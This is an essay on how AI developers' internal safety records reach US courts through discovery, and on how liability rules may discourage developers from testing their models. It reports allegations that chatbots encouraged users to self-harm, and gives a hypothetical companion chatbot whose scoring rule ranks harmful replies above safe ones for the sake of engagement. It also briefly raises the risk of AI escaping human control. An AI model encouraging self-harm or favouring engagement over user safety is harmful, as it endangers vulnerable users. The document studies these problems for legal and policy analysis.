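# When AI safety records become evidence against the developer: the incentive not to look, and its remedies

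## How a company's internal records reach court and what they prove

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data that the other requests. These include private files, so an employee's memo about a danger can become the injured person's best evidence. Makers of cars, drugs and chemicals have faced such requests for decades. AI developers are newer to them, but by December 2026 they were defending suits from the families of people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, from survivors of a school shooting in British Columbia, and from the attorney general of Kentucky.

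Lawyers have long suspected that the prospect of discovery in a lawsuit changes what companies choose to find out. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, extends this suspicion to AI in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models, while society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. Whether he is right depends on how a document gets from an employee's laptop to a jury and what the jury is allowed to conclude from it.

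Most of these suits are brought under tort law, the largely judge-made rules that let injured people sue for compensation. Each of the 50 states has its own version. A company is liable for negligence if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is liable for harm it causes even if it took care.

### One report, from desk to jury

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a company that runs a companion chatbot plays a depressed fifteen-year-old in 400 scripted conversations in March. The chatbot encourages self-harm in 31 of them. In a second run with a filter switched on, the count falls to 3. The engineer sends two managers a four-page report that describes these results and recommends the filter. The filter also makes conversations shorter, and the company launches without it. In September a teenager who used the chatbot dies.

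The story is imaginary but plausible. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes a court filing in which Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI's chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves.

In March the company is probably free to delete the report. The duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, which here might be when the family's lawyer writes in October. From then on the company must suspend any routine deletion that would erase the report, and a court can penalise it for failing to. If an automatic policy had erased the file in June, the company would usually have done nothing wrong, though the family might argue that the report itself made a lawsuit foreseeable from the start.

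If the family sues in federal court, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern the exchange of documents. State courts, where families have filed many of the chatbot suits, have their own broadly similar rules. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* requires a company to volunteer only the documents that it may use to support its own side, so the family has to ask for a damaging report. The family can request any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if the material would not be admissible at trial. The family need not know that the report exists, because a request for all tests of how the chatbot responds to users who mention self-harm would cover it. The company then has 30 days to respond, and if it objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything.

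The family's lawyers can also question employees under oath and require the company to send a witness to speak for it, and judges enforce this. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the judge's finding in the copyright litigation against OpenAI that the company's witness was not properly prepared. The same ruling ordered OpenAI to produce the journal of one of its founders, Greg Brockman. In most of continental Europe, litigants have no general right to search an opponent's files. They usually have to identify the particular document they want and persuade a judge to order it.

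Before the company hands over the report, its lawyers check it for attorney-client privilege, the rule that excludes from evidence confidential communications made to get legal advice. The engineer wrote to managers about a product, so the privilege does not apply. If the company claims it anyway, it must say so openly and describe the document well enough for the family to contest the claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025), the judge in the copyright litigation rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims in October 2025 for most of the requested messages and emails because they did not qualify as legal advice.

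The family's lawyers will probably receive the report under a protective order. A judge who finds good cause can limit who sees trade secrets and commercial information, and how. Protective orders also allow very sensitive material to be disclosed. When OpenAI resisted handing over 20 million ChatGPT user logs, the judge said that removing identifying details, combined with a protective order, dealt with the privacy risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

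A protective order mainly governs what the parties do with material they exchange. Once a document enters the court's own file, the public has a presumptive right to see it, and the company needs a much stronger reason to keep it secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI fought to keep the shooter's chat logs sealed in the suits over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an eighteen-year-old ChatGPT user had killed eight people. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found no specific, compelling reason to seal the logs and called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published much of the content. She allowed only narrow redactions, chiefly for advice on weapons and explosives. She declined to redact possible sexual content because ChatGPT's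 responses to a user who called herself a minor were a central issue in the cases. That reasoning should worry developers who count on sealing, since it makes a record harder to seal the more important it is to the case.

The last requirement before a record can go to the jury is that it be admissible. Courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they treat an employee's statement about matters within the job as the company's own, so the court will probably admit the engineer's report.

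The vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). A damaging internal document therefore matters most in settlement negotiations, where both sides are guessing how a jury would react to it. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) considers that reaction from the point of view of companies trying to limit their liability. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company disabled an AI application's safety features by default because internal metrics showed that visible guardrails reduced engagement. The paper says the engineers' trade-offs were rational as technical decisions but look "ominous" in a product liability case.

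### What else can make the same journey

The engineer's report is one example of AI internals, meaning what is inside or behind an AI system. Other kinds are:

- the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the intermediate values that the network computes while it handles a particular input
- stated objectives, such as scoring rules, written instructions to the model and the guidelines that human raters follow
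- reasoning logs, in which some models write out intermediate steps before they answer
- test results, including attempts by staff to provoke bad behaviour and A/B tests that compare two versions of a product on live users
- the developer's analyses of all these, from research reports to the slides for a launch meeting

Users' chat logs and employees' messages reach court the same way. The ruling that covered Brockman's journal also ordered OpenAI to produce collections of 78 million and 10 million logs, with users' identities removed.

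The federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" what the other side holds, including electronic data. A plaintiff's expert could therefore ask to repeat the engineer's 400 conversations, or to run tests the company never tried. The company would object to the cost and to the exposure of its trade secrets, and a judge would have to weigh the request. But even a developer that writes nothing down still has the model, which is itself evidence.

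How much anyone can learn from the model depends on how the developer built it. A readable objective is a goal written in a form that people can inspect and edit. Suppose the companion chatbot drafts several replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score, where

score = 5 × E + 2 × R − 1 × H

Here E is the predicted chance that the user keeps talking, R is the predicted user rating and H is the estimated chance that the reply encourages self-harm, each between 0 and 1. A dangerous reply with E = 0.9, R = 0.8 and H = 0.7 scores 5.4, so it ranks above a harmless one with E = 0.6, R = 0.7 and H = 0, which scores 4.4. A lawyer could work through this on a whiteboard in two minutes and then ask who set the weight on E at 5 and the penalty on H at 1.

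An opaque model is a system trained end to end, whose goals people can only infer from its behaviour or from study of its network. The large language model behind a chatbot, for example, may favour replies that keep people talking because raters or users rewarded such replies during training, but this preference isn't written in any file. Real products often mix the two types. An opaque model may be given a page of plain-English instructions, which a court can read as easily as an email.

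### What the record can prove

The engineer's report is most simply used to prove notice, meaning that the company knew of the danger, or had received a warning of it, before the harm. Notice matters most in claims that the company failed to warn users. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant "knew or reasonably should have known" that the product was dangerous or likely to be. The report proves that the company knew, so the family doesn't have to prove that it should have known.

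The duty can also continue after launch. New Mexico's model jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, a database of the state's law, requires a supplier who later learns of a risk, or with ordinary care should know of it, to use ordinary care to avoid it. California's instruction on failure to recall or retrofit, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), is harder to satisfy, because the plaintiff must show, among other things, that the defendant became aware of the defect after the sale. An internal record of what the company learned, and when, could therefore decide a California claim. Chatbot developers are unusually exposed to claims about their conduct after launch, since they typically run the product on their own servers, monitor it in use and can change it quickly.

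In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a flaw in the product's design makes it unreasonably dangerous, often by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, a guide from an insurance-claims trade body, describes the two tests that California recognises. The first is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use or misuse, in the wording of the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025). What the company knew is irrelevant to this test. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and here the engineer's second run hurts the company because it showed that a filter cut the failures from 31 to 3. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of California's supreme court, once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company must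 prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and the report makes that hard to do. Many other states leave the burden with the plaintiff. There, a family without such a report would have to hire an expert to devise a safer chatbot and persuade the jury that the company could have built it.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a "product". In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought most courts would not treat software as a product when it isn't part of a physical one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app to proceed.

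Causation is usually the hardest element for the family to prove. The Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2003) requires that the negligence was "a substantial factor in causing" the harm, and a teenager who dies by suicide may have had many troubles. Chat logs are the main evidence of what the user and the chatbot said to each other, and they can help either side. In the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's position that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chat history shows it did not cause his death.

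Internal test results also bear on causation, though less directly. A plaintiff in negligence must show that the careless part of the company's conduct caused the injury. If the carelessness was a failure to test, the plaintiff must show that testing would have changed the outcome. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, and that they relax it further when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 case, a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused the accident. If Ramakrishnan is right, the engineer's report proves carelessness,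 and the strength of that proof also makes the judge more willing to let the jury decide causation.

Suppose next that the company's website said in May that the chatbot had been tested and was safe for teenagers. Federal and state consumer-protection statutes forbid misleading claims that matter to buyers, and many do not require proof of intent to deceive. The March report shows that the claim was false when the company made it. The company could have avoided this problem by saying nothing about safety, but not by skipping the tests and making the claim anyway, because the Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it.

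The largest sums are at stake in punitive damages, which juries award beyond compensation to punish malice or the conscious disregard of a known risk. A widely cited summary of American tort law, which Ramakrishnan quotes, allows them for "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A company can hardly disregard a danger it has never heard of, so proof of knowledge matters more here than anywhere else. It also matters who saw the report, because California allows punitive damages against a corporation only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the misconduct or knowingly disregarded it. The family may fall short if the two managers were junior and told nobody, but the case is worth much more if one of them forwarded the report to a vice-president who replied "not before launch".

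These records could still hurt a developer under strict liability, even though the developer's care would no longer be at issue. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of culpability could still lead to punitive damages and would tend to inflate jury awards for pain and suffering.

### Why not knowing is only a partial defence

If the engineer never ran the test, the company can honestly say that it did not know. This is only a limited defense to an ordinary negligence claim, because the second half of the California phrase, "reasonably should have known", covers what lawyers call constructive knowledge. Under New Mexico's instruction on warnings, NMOneSource's *13-1415. Duty of the supplier; warning*, a supplier has no duty to warn of a risk unknown to it unless ordinary care would have revealed the risk.

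Ordinary care includes testing. In *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a 1973 asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that they had a duty to test and inspect their products. Many courts treat testing as part of the duties to design carefully and to warn, and do not let a plaintiff sue for failure to test alone. Even so, a company cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about a danger that a reasonable test would have revealed. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts also take a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so once rival developers routinely test chatbots for encouragement of self-harm, a developer's failure to do so would be strong evidence against it.

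Ignorance is a stronger defense in some situations. California's strict-liability instruction on warnings, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), covers risks that were known or knowable in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge at the time of sale. A developer could argue that a quirk of its model was neither if only the developer's own testing would have exposed it and that test was never run. Ignorance is also a stronger defense when it concerns a particular user rather than the product. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months before the attack.

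Ignorance protects a company most against punitive damages. Showing that it should have known of a risk can support an award of compensation, but does not by itself prove the conscious disregard that punitive damages usually require. Courts limit this protection through the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly likely to exist and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. An executive who cancels the self-harm tests after reading a worrying summary fits that description, but a company that never planned any tests and has no such summary usually does not. Plaintiffs can still argue that releasing an untested chatbot to teenagers was reckless in itself, and some juries would agree, but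 they would have no internal document like the engineer's four pages to support the argument.

### How a record of testing helps the company, and where the worry begins

But testing is often the company's best defence. If the company in the story had launched with the filter on, its lawyers would want the jury to see the report, which would show that it had looked for the danger, found it and cut it by nine-tenths. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that precautions reduce a developer's exposure by making injuries less likely and by making a finding of negligence less likely when an injury does occur.

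Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about dangerously misaligned behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. Each defendant claimed instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI's answer in the Raine case cites "thorough testing", including tests related to users' mental health, and a published safety scorecard. The family alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to beat a rival's launch. Both sides are disputing what testing was done, and a company with no testing record would have had little to put in its answer.

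A company has to decide whether to test before it knows the result. If the test finds nothing, or a problem that is cheap to fix, it will help the company in court. If it finds a problem that is expensive to fix, the company must either pay for the fix or launch with a record showing that it knew about the problem. A company that fears an expensive finding may prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan thinks this pressure may be stronger in AI than in other dangerous industries, because the makers of cars and chemicals also answer to regulators who can require tests and reports.

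One worry is that developers will skip a test, narrow it until it cannot find much, or have people discuss the results by phone. Another is that they will not build systems that others can inspect. Ramakrishnan gives an example from the way companies release models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it, and the logs may later prove that the model helped with a cyberattack. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download keeps no such logs, and the victims will struggle to show which model the attacker used. The riskier form of release therefore leaves less evidence. The same reasoning could apply to the design of the model itself, if a company's lawyers fear a scoring rule with a 5 and a 1 in it more than a network that nobody can read. A company that decides not to test can reverse that decision within a week, but it may have to keep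 an unreadable design for as long as it sells the product.

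## When not testing costs a company less than testing

A company doesn't know in advance what a safety test will find, so it has to compare the likely costs of testing and of not testing. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) analysed which liability rules lead a company to make the choice that is best for society. He found that strict liability does, because a company that pays for every injury it causes saves the full cost of any injury it prevents. It therefore buys information about a danger whenever the information is worth its price.

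Negligence is less dependable. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports that Shavell found it produces the right amount of investigation only under some versions of the rule. The versions differ, for example, in whether a court judges only the company's precautions or also its decision to stay uninformed. In a separate 1992 paper, Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued that negligence can even give a company too much incentive to learn, because a company that finds out what care the courts expect, and takes it, pays nothing for the injuries that still happen.

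In these models the threat of a lawsuit usually encourages testing. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, objects that Shavell assumed injured people could learn about the risk from somebody other than the manufacturer. If nobody else is likely to do the research, a manufacturer that decides against it limits what its victims will be able to prove.

### Immunity for ignorance

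Wagner wrote about products such as asbestos, which cause illness years after exposure. A cancer patient who sues the maker of a chemical must first produce studies showing that the chemical can cause that kind of illness. Without such studies, the case usually fails before trial.

Some of the missing knowledge is practically impossible to obtain. A laboratory would have to feed a chemical to three million animals, and compare them with three million others, to show with 95% confidence that it causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. Other gaps exist only because nobody has paid for ordinary tests. Courts make the plaintiff bear the consequences of both kinds of gap, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

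Testing does not reliably protect a manufacturer in court. Some courts excuse a company from liability for hazards that only later science revealed, if its research was state of the art. But some states reject this defence, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. If a jury decides that the testing fell slightly short, the company loses the defence and the plaintiff can use any bad results against it.

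Wagner's main evidence is that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. That shows how little companies tested, but not that liability was the reason, since tests also cost money and regulators rarely required them. Wagner holds the liability rules only partly responsible, and notes that nobody had tried to measure their effect on testing for delayed harms. The argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only illnesses that appear long after exposure, which are much harder to trace than immediate injuries.

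AI harms vary in how easily they can be traced to a product. When a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, the chat log shows which product he used and when. If a model helps somebody design a pathogen, investigators may never learn that the person used a model.

Besides staying ignorant, companies can control the research on which their liability depends. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) describes how many have postponed or reduced their liability this way, particularly in biomedicine.

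### The company's sum

The argument is easier to check with numbers. Let p be the chance that a product contains a hazard, H the harm that the hazard does if nobody fixes it, and h the harm that remains after a fix. The test costs T and the fix costs F. The company's costs are then

not testing = p × a × H

testing = T + p × (the smaller of F + c × h and b × m × H)

Here a is the chance that the company has to pay for the harm when it has no internal record of the hazard. If a record shows that it knew and did nothing, that chance is b, and punitive damages multiply the payment by m. If it knew and fixed the hazard, the chance that it has to pay for the remaining harm is c. The second formula contains "the smaller of" because a company that finds a hazard will either fix it or leave it, whichever costs less.

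In this illustrative example, a test costs $1m and the hazard is present with probability 0.2. The hazard does $100m of harm if left alone, and a $40m fix cuts that to $10m. The company's chance of having to pay damages is 0.3 if it has no record of the hazard, 0.5 if it found and fixed the hazard, and 0.7 if its records show that it ignored the hazard, in which case the damages also double.

If the company doesn't test, it expects to pay 0.2 × 0.3 × $100m, or $6m. If it tests and finds the hazard, it will fix it, because the fix costs $40m plus an expected $5m in damages, while leaving the hazard alone would cost an expected 0.7 × 2 × $100m, or $140m. The expected cost of testing is therefore $1m + 0.2 × $45m, or $10m, which is $4m more than the expected cost of not testing.

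For society as a whole, testing costs less than not testing. Without a test, the expected harm is 0.2 × $100m, or $20m. With a test, the expected cost of the test, the fix and the remaining harm is $1m + 0.2 × $50m, or $11m. The company's choice not to test therefore leaves society $9m worse off on average.

The price of the test hardly matters here, because even with a free test the company's expected cost would be $9m, compared with $6m if it didn't test. The price of the fix matters a great deal. The company would test if the fix cost less than $20m, while society would want the test as long as the fix cost less than $85m. For a chatbot, the price of the fix includes lost business, as when conversations got shorter after the engineer in the earlier example switched on the filter.

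A stronger suspicion doesn't give the company a reason to test either. If the chance of a hazard is 0.5, not testing costs the company $15m and testing costs $23.5m, so the gap widens from $4m to $8.5m. The more reason a company has to worry, the more it saves by not testing, unless a jury would punish it for ignoring its suspicions. Wilful blindness and the "should have known" standard matter because both raise a, the chance of paying without a record. In the base example, the company starts to test once a passes 0.5. If all of its rivals tested for the same hazard, juries might well make it pay that often even without a record.

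### Why the problem may be worse for AI

Ramakrishnan builds on Wagner's work but doesn't blame the courts alone. Lawsuits give a company more reason to avoid bad test results, but it would have some reason even if nobody could sue, because such results can damage its reputation and bring unwanted scrutiny.

He argues that AI is special mainly because outsiders are less able to do the research. Government laboratories test chemicals, though slowly. By 1987 the federal programme had run animal cancer studies on 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated. For frontier AI, the companies that build the models hold much of the expertise and the newest technology. Independent testers need those companies' permission to examine the models, so they have a strong reason not to offend them. The other sources of information that Shavell took for granted are therefore scarcer for AI than for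 chemicals.

AI is easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run three million scripted conversations on its own computers, whereas a laboratory cannot keep six million mice. The scripts may not resemble what real users do, but Wagner would probably still class much of what developers don't know about their chatbots as preventable ignorance.

Ramakrishnan worries most about the most severe risks, which are harder to study. Researchers don't yet understand well how an AI system might escape human control, or how much it might help someone make a biological weapon. He thinks learning more about such risks may be the most urgent task in governing AI, and he finds it "quite disturbing" that the one general body of law that governs the field can discourage this research. He warns against assuming either that AI companies are driven only by self-interest or that they are much more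 altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

Ramakrishnan's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. His discussion of these incentives names no AI developer that skipped a test for fear of a lawsuit. The suits he cites allege that OpenAI cut its testing short to launch ahead of Google, a commercial motive that would exist even if no one could sue. He is broadly right to contrast AI developers with the regulated makers of cars and chemicals, but his footnotes cite recent California and New York statutes that require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols.

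In a 2024 newspaper article titled "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and the government must require developers to investigate risks, with independent parties checking their work. He also lists changes legislatures could make to liability, such as extra damages for failing to investigate, but doubts they would be enough.

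### Whether strict liability would cure it

If a company avoids paying because victims cannot prove that it was careless, a natural remedy is to stop requiring that proof. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

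Suppose a legislature does this, and victims can always trace the harm to the company. Without testing, the company's expected cost is now 0.2 × $100m, or $20m. With testing, it is $1m + 0.2 × ($40m + $10m), or $11m. These equal society's costs, so the company tests, as Shavell's analysis predicts.

Now suppose victims can trace the harm 30% of the time without the company's records and 90% of the time with them. Not testing again costs $6m. Testing costs $1m + 0.2 × ($40m + 0.9 × $10m), or $10.8m, so the company goes back to not testing.

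| | Cost of not testing | Cost of testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $6m | $10m | No |
| Strict liability, harm always traced | $20m | $11m | Yes |
| Strict liability, harm traced 30% of the time without records and 90% with them | $6m | $10.8m | No |
| Society's cost | $20m | $11m | It should |

Whether strict liability gets the company to test depends on why the company so rarely pays when it has no records. In the negligence case, the 0.3 chance of paying reflects two things the victim must prove: that the harm came from the company and that the company was careless. If victims can prove the first 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time, strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness and doubles the chance of paying to 0.6. Not testing then costs the company $12m, so it tests. If tracing the harm to the company is the only difficulty, strict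 liability changes almost nothing. With these numbers, strict liability leads the company to test once victims can trace the harm without the company's records at least 54% of the time.

Weil's argument is stronger when the source of the harm is clear, as when a company's own chatbot talks to a teenager. Ramakrishnan's is stronger when the source is hard to trace, as in his example of published weights, which leave no logs to show which model an attacker used. Strict liability can do damage in such cases, because publishing weights makes harm harder to trace and also leaves the developer less able to prevent misuse.

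Suppose, again only for illustration, that a model kept on the developer's servers has a 10% chance of contributing to a $100m attack, and that victims can trace 90% of such attacks. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance rises to 20%, but victims can trace only 30% of the attacks. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $9m if it keeps the model on its servers and $6m if it publishes the weights, even though publishing doubles the chance of an attack.

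A negligence rule can reverse this, because a developer that chooses the riskier release without a good reason is more likely to lose in court. If juries would find the developer careless 30% of the time for the hosted model and 90% of the time for the published one, its expected payments are $2.7m for hosting and $5.4m for publishing. But if juries found both releases careless 30% of the time, publishing would again be cheaper, at $1.8m.

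The two examples differ because a test can lead to a fix, which reduces the harm the company might have to pay for, while a log only helps to show who caused the harm. Strict liability can therefore give a company more reason to test and less reason to keep logs. Ramakrishnan concludes that the incentive to avoid evidence is worse under strict liability in one respect and worse under negligence in another. He describes strict liability as at most a partial cure, which seems right, but it could solve much of the problem for a company whose products are easy to identify as the cause of harm.

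Larger awards could make up for victims' difficulty in tracing harm to the company. If victims succeed 30% of the time, a court could set damages at three and a third times the harm, which would raise the cost of not testing back to $20m. The company would then test, because testing would cost $15m even if it paid the same multiple on the harm left after the fix. But the multiple would have to apply whether or not the company knew of the danger, and ordinary punitive damages usually depend on what it knew. Weil's plan includes a version of punitive damages, along with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

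Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when companies can buy insurance, learning about a risk may leave them worse off under either rule. A company that doesn't know how dangerous its product is can buy insurance at a price based on the average danger, but one that finds out may have to pay a higher price. Insurers reduce this effect when they raise premiums after claims, but a company that causes a catastrophe may not survive until its next renewal.

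### Unpredictable behaviour, and bankruptcy

Weil also argues for strict liability on grounds that don't depend on records. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil holds that a court in a negligence case looks for a precaution that the company should have taken. If a model does something that current science cannot predict or prevent, no such precaution exists, and negligence "has no purchase". Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be careless. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger, because a jury that hears that a company couldn't control its product may well ask why the company sold it.

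His other main objection concerns harms too large for any company to pay for, but his own numbers support it less than he suggests. He imagines a developer with $5bn in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200bn. Basic safety measures cost $10m and leave a 1% chance of disaster, advanced ones cost $50m and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200m and leave 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5bn. Moving from basic to advanced measures costs it $40m more and reduces its expected loss by only $25m, so it stops at basic. Under negligence, if a jury would treat advanced measures as reasonable care, the same $40m frees the developer from liability altogether. That removes its entire $50m expected loss, so it upgrades.

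But even complete protection would not persuade the developer to pay the extra $190m for comprehensive measures, although they would cut society's expected loss from $2bn to $200m. Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either upgrade, but for the comprehensive one the incentive is far smaller than the cost. That weakens his case for negligence over strict liability but strengthens his case for regulation. He adds that a developer already facing a ruinous claim may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it.

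### What a negligence suit brings to light

Negligence liability also has the advantage of informing the public, because plaintiffs have to investigate what a company did and why in order to prove carelessness. Plaintiffs who can win without proving fault have less reason to investigate. Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that customers and others use what these investigations reveal to avoid risky companies, and that this helps to justify the fault-based system that most economists criticise.

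Ramakrishnan accepts part of this. He points to research suggesting that lawsuits have helped prompt car recalls, but he thinks plaintiffs would still look for evidence of bad conduct under a more generous rule, because such evidence raises damages. He also objects to making an injured person with a strong case do extra work for everyone else's benefit.

Jacob and Shapira's argument, like Shavell's, works only if the files contain something worth finding. In a related formal model, *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* finds that outsiders learn more from suits over fault than from strict liability only if the evidence about a company's conduct is informative enough, and that otherwise such evidence can add noise. A company that expects plaintiffs to search its files can make them less informative by not testing. The public would then learn that the company hadn't tested, which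 is worth knowing, but not what the test would have found.

### When somebody writes the warning down

This section has so far assumed that the company decides whether a record will exist, but often an employee makes that decision. In *The 6D effect* (short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers"), a blog post addressed to people who work on frontier AI, Casper (2023) argues that one written warning can make a company much more cautious. The legal exposure that leads companies to avoid creating records also gives them a reason to act carefully once a record exists.

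Suppose the hazard in the base example is real and the company's managers learn of it only in conversation. If they can count on the conversation staying private, leaving the hazard alone has an expected cost of 0.3 × $100m, or $30m. Fixing it would cost $40m plus an expected $3m in damages, so they leave it. Then an engineer puts the finding in an email. Leaving the hazard alone now has an expected cost of $140m and fixing it costs $45m, so the managers fix it. The email saves society $50m but raises the company's expected cost by $15m, from $30m to $45m.

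The first half of that example also suggests that keeping test results out of court would not by itself make the company safer, because a company that expects to pay for only 30% of the harm has little reason to fix the problems it finds.

A written warning can give a company that preferred not to test a strong reason to do so, even before anyone has found a hazard. Suppose the engineer writes only that the product might have the hazard and that somebody should check. If a jury would treat an ignored warning as harshly as an ignored test result, doing nothing now costs the company 0.2 × $140m, or $28m, while testing still costs $10m.

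Doubling damages can put too much pressure on the company, which would then spend up to $135m on a fix that prevents $90m of harm. It may also have to investigate many false warnings, because nobody can tell at the time which ones are false.

Companies know that their records can become evidence against them, and they try to prevent this. Casper quotes legal advice on "safe communication" that warns businesses about employees who create "bad documents", including the engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible flaw. Casper urges employees to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and safety-focused companies to adopt explicit policies to document every discussion of risk. The companies that most need such a policy have the least reason to adopt it, because doing so means giving up the cheaper option in the base example.

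One of Casper's examples also shows a limit to this effect. Casper cites *Hardwick v. 3M*, a class action over the industrial chemicals known as PFAS, as a case in which proof that the company had known of the risks since the 1970s led to a ruling against it. But in November 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because the plaintiff, a firefighter with PFAS in his blood, could not show which companies had made them.

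## Product cases in which the maker's own safety analysis was used against it

The $100m hazard example assumed that a company pays double if its records show that it ignored a danger. Cases over the Ford Pinto, General Motors' fuel tanks and cigarettes give a rough check on that assumption. Critics of the courts cite the two car cases as proof that juries punish companies for thinking about safety at all. Whether the critics are right depends on what the juries saw and whether they were punishing the analysis or the company's failure to act on it.

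### What the Pinto jury saw

On 28 May 1972 a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto burst into flames. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns a few days later. Her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and body.

Ford had crash-tested the Pinto's design, partly to see whether it would meet a proposed federal limit on fuel leaks in a 20 mph crash, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981). The car failed. In one test at 21 mph, the impact tore the filler neck from the tank and a bolt head punctured the tank. The court listed fixes that would have cost between $1.80 and about $10 a car. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have combined a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space, which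 would have made the tank safe in a 34 to 38 mph collision with a car the size of the one that hit the Pinto in this case.

The jury also saw a report that Ford engineers had written to plan for expected federal standards and presented in April 1971 at a meeting chaired by a vice-president. It recommended saving $20.9m by waiting until 1976, instead of 1974, to fit Ford's cars with a protective part that cost $4 to $8 per car. Harley Copp, who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that top management knew the fuel tank was vulnerable and went ahead to save money.

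Copp told the jury that Ford had forced him into early retirement for speaking out about safety. Ford said the reasons were absences and poor work. The appeal court held that the jury could hear about the dispute, because firing an executive for advocating safety would show management's attitude toward it. A company that forces out an employee who warns about safety may therefore give the other side both a witness and more evidence.

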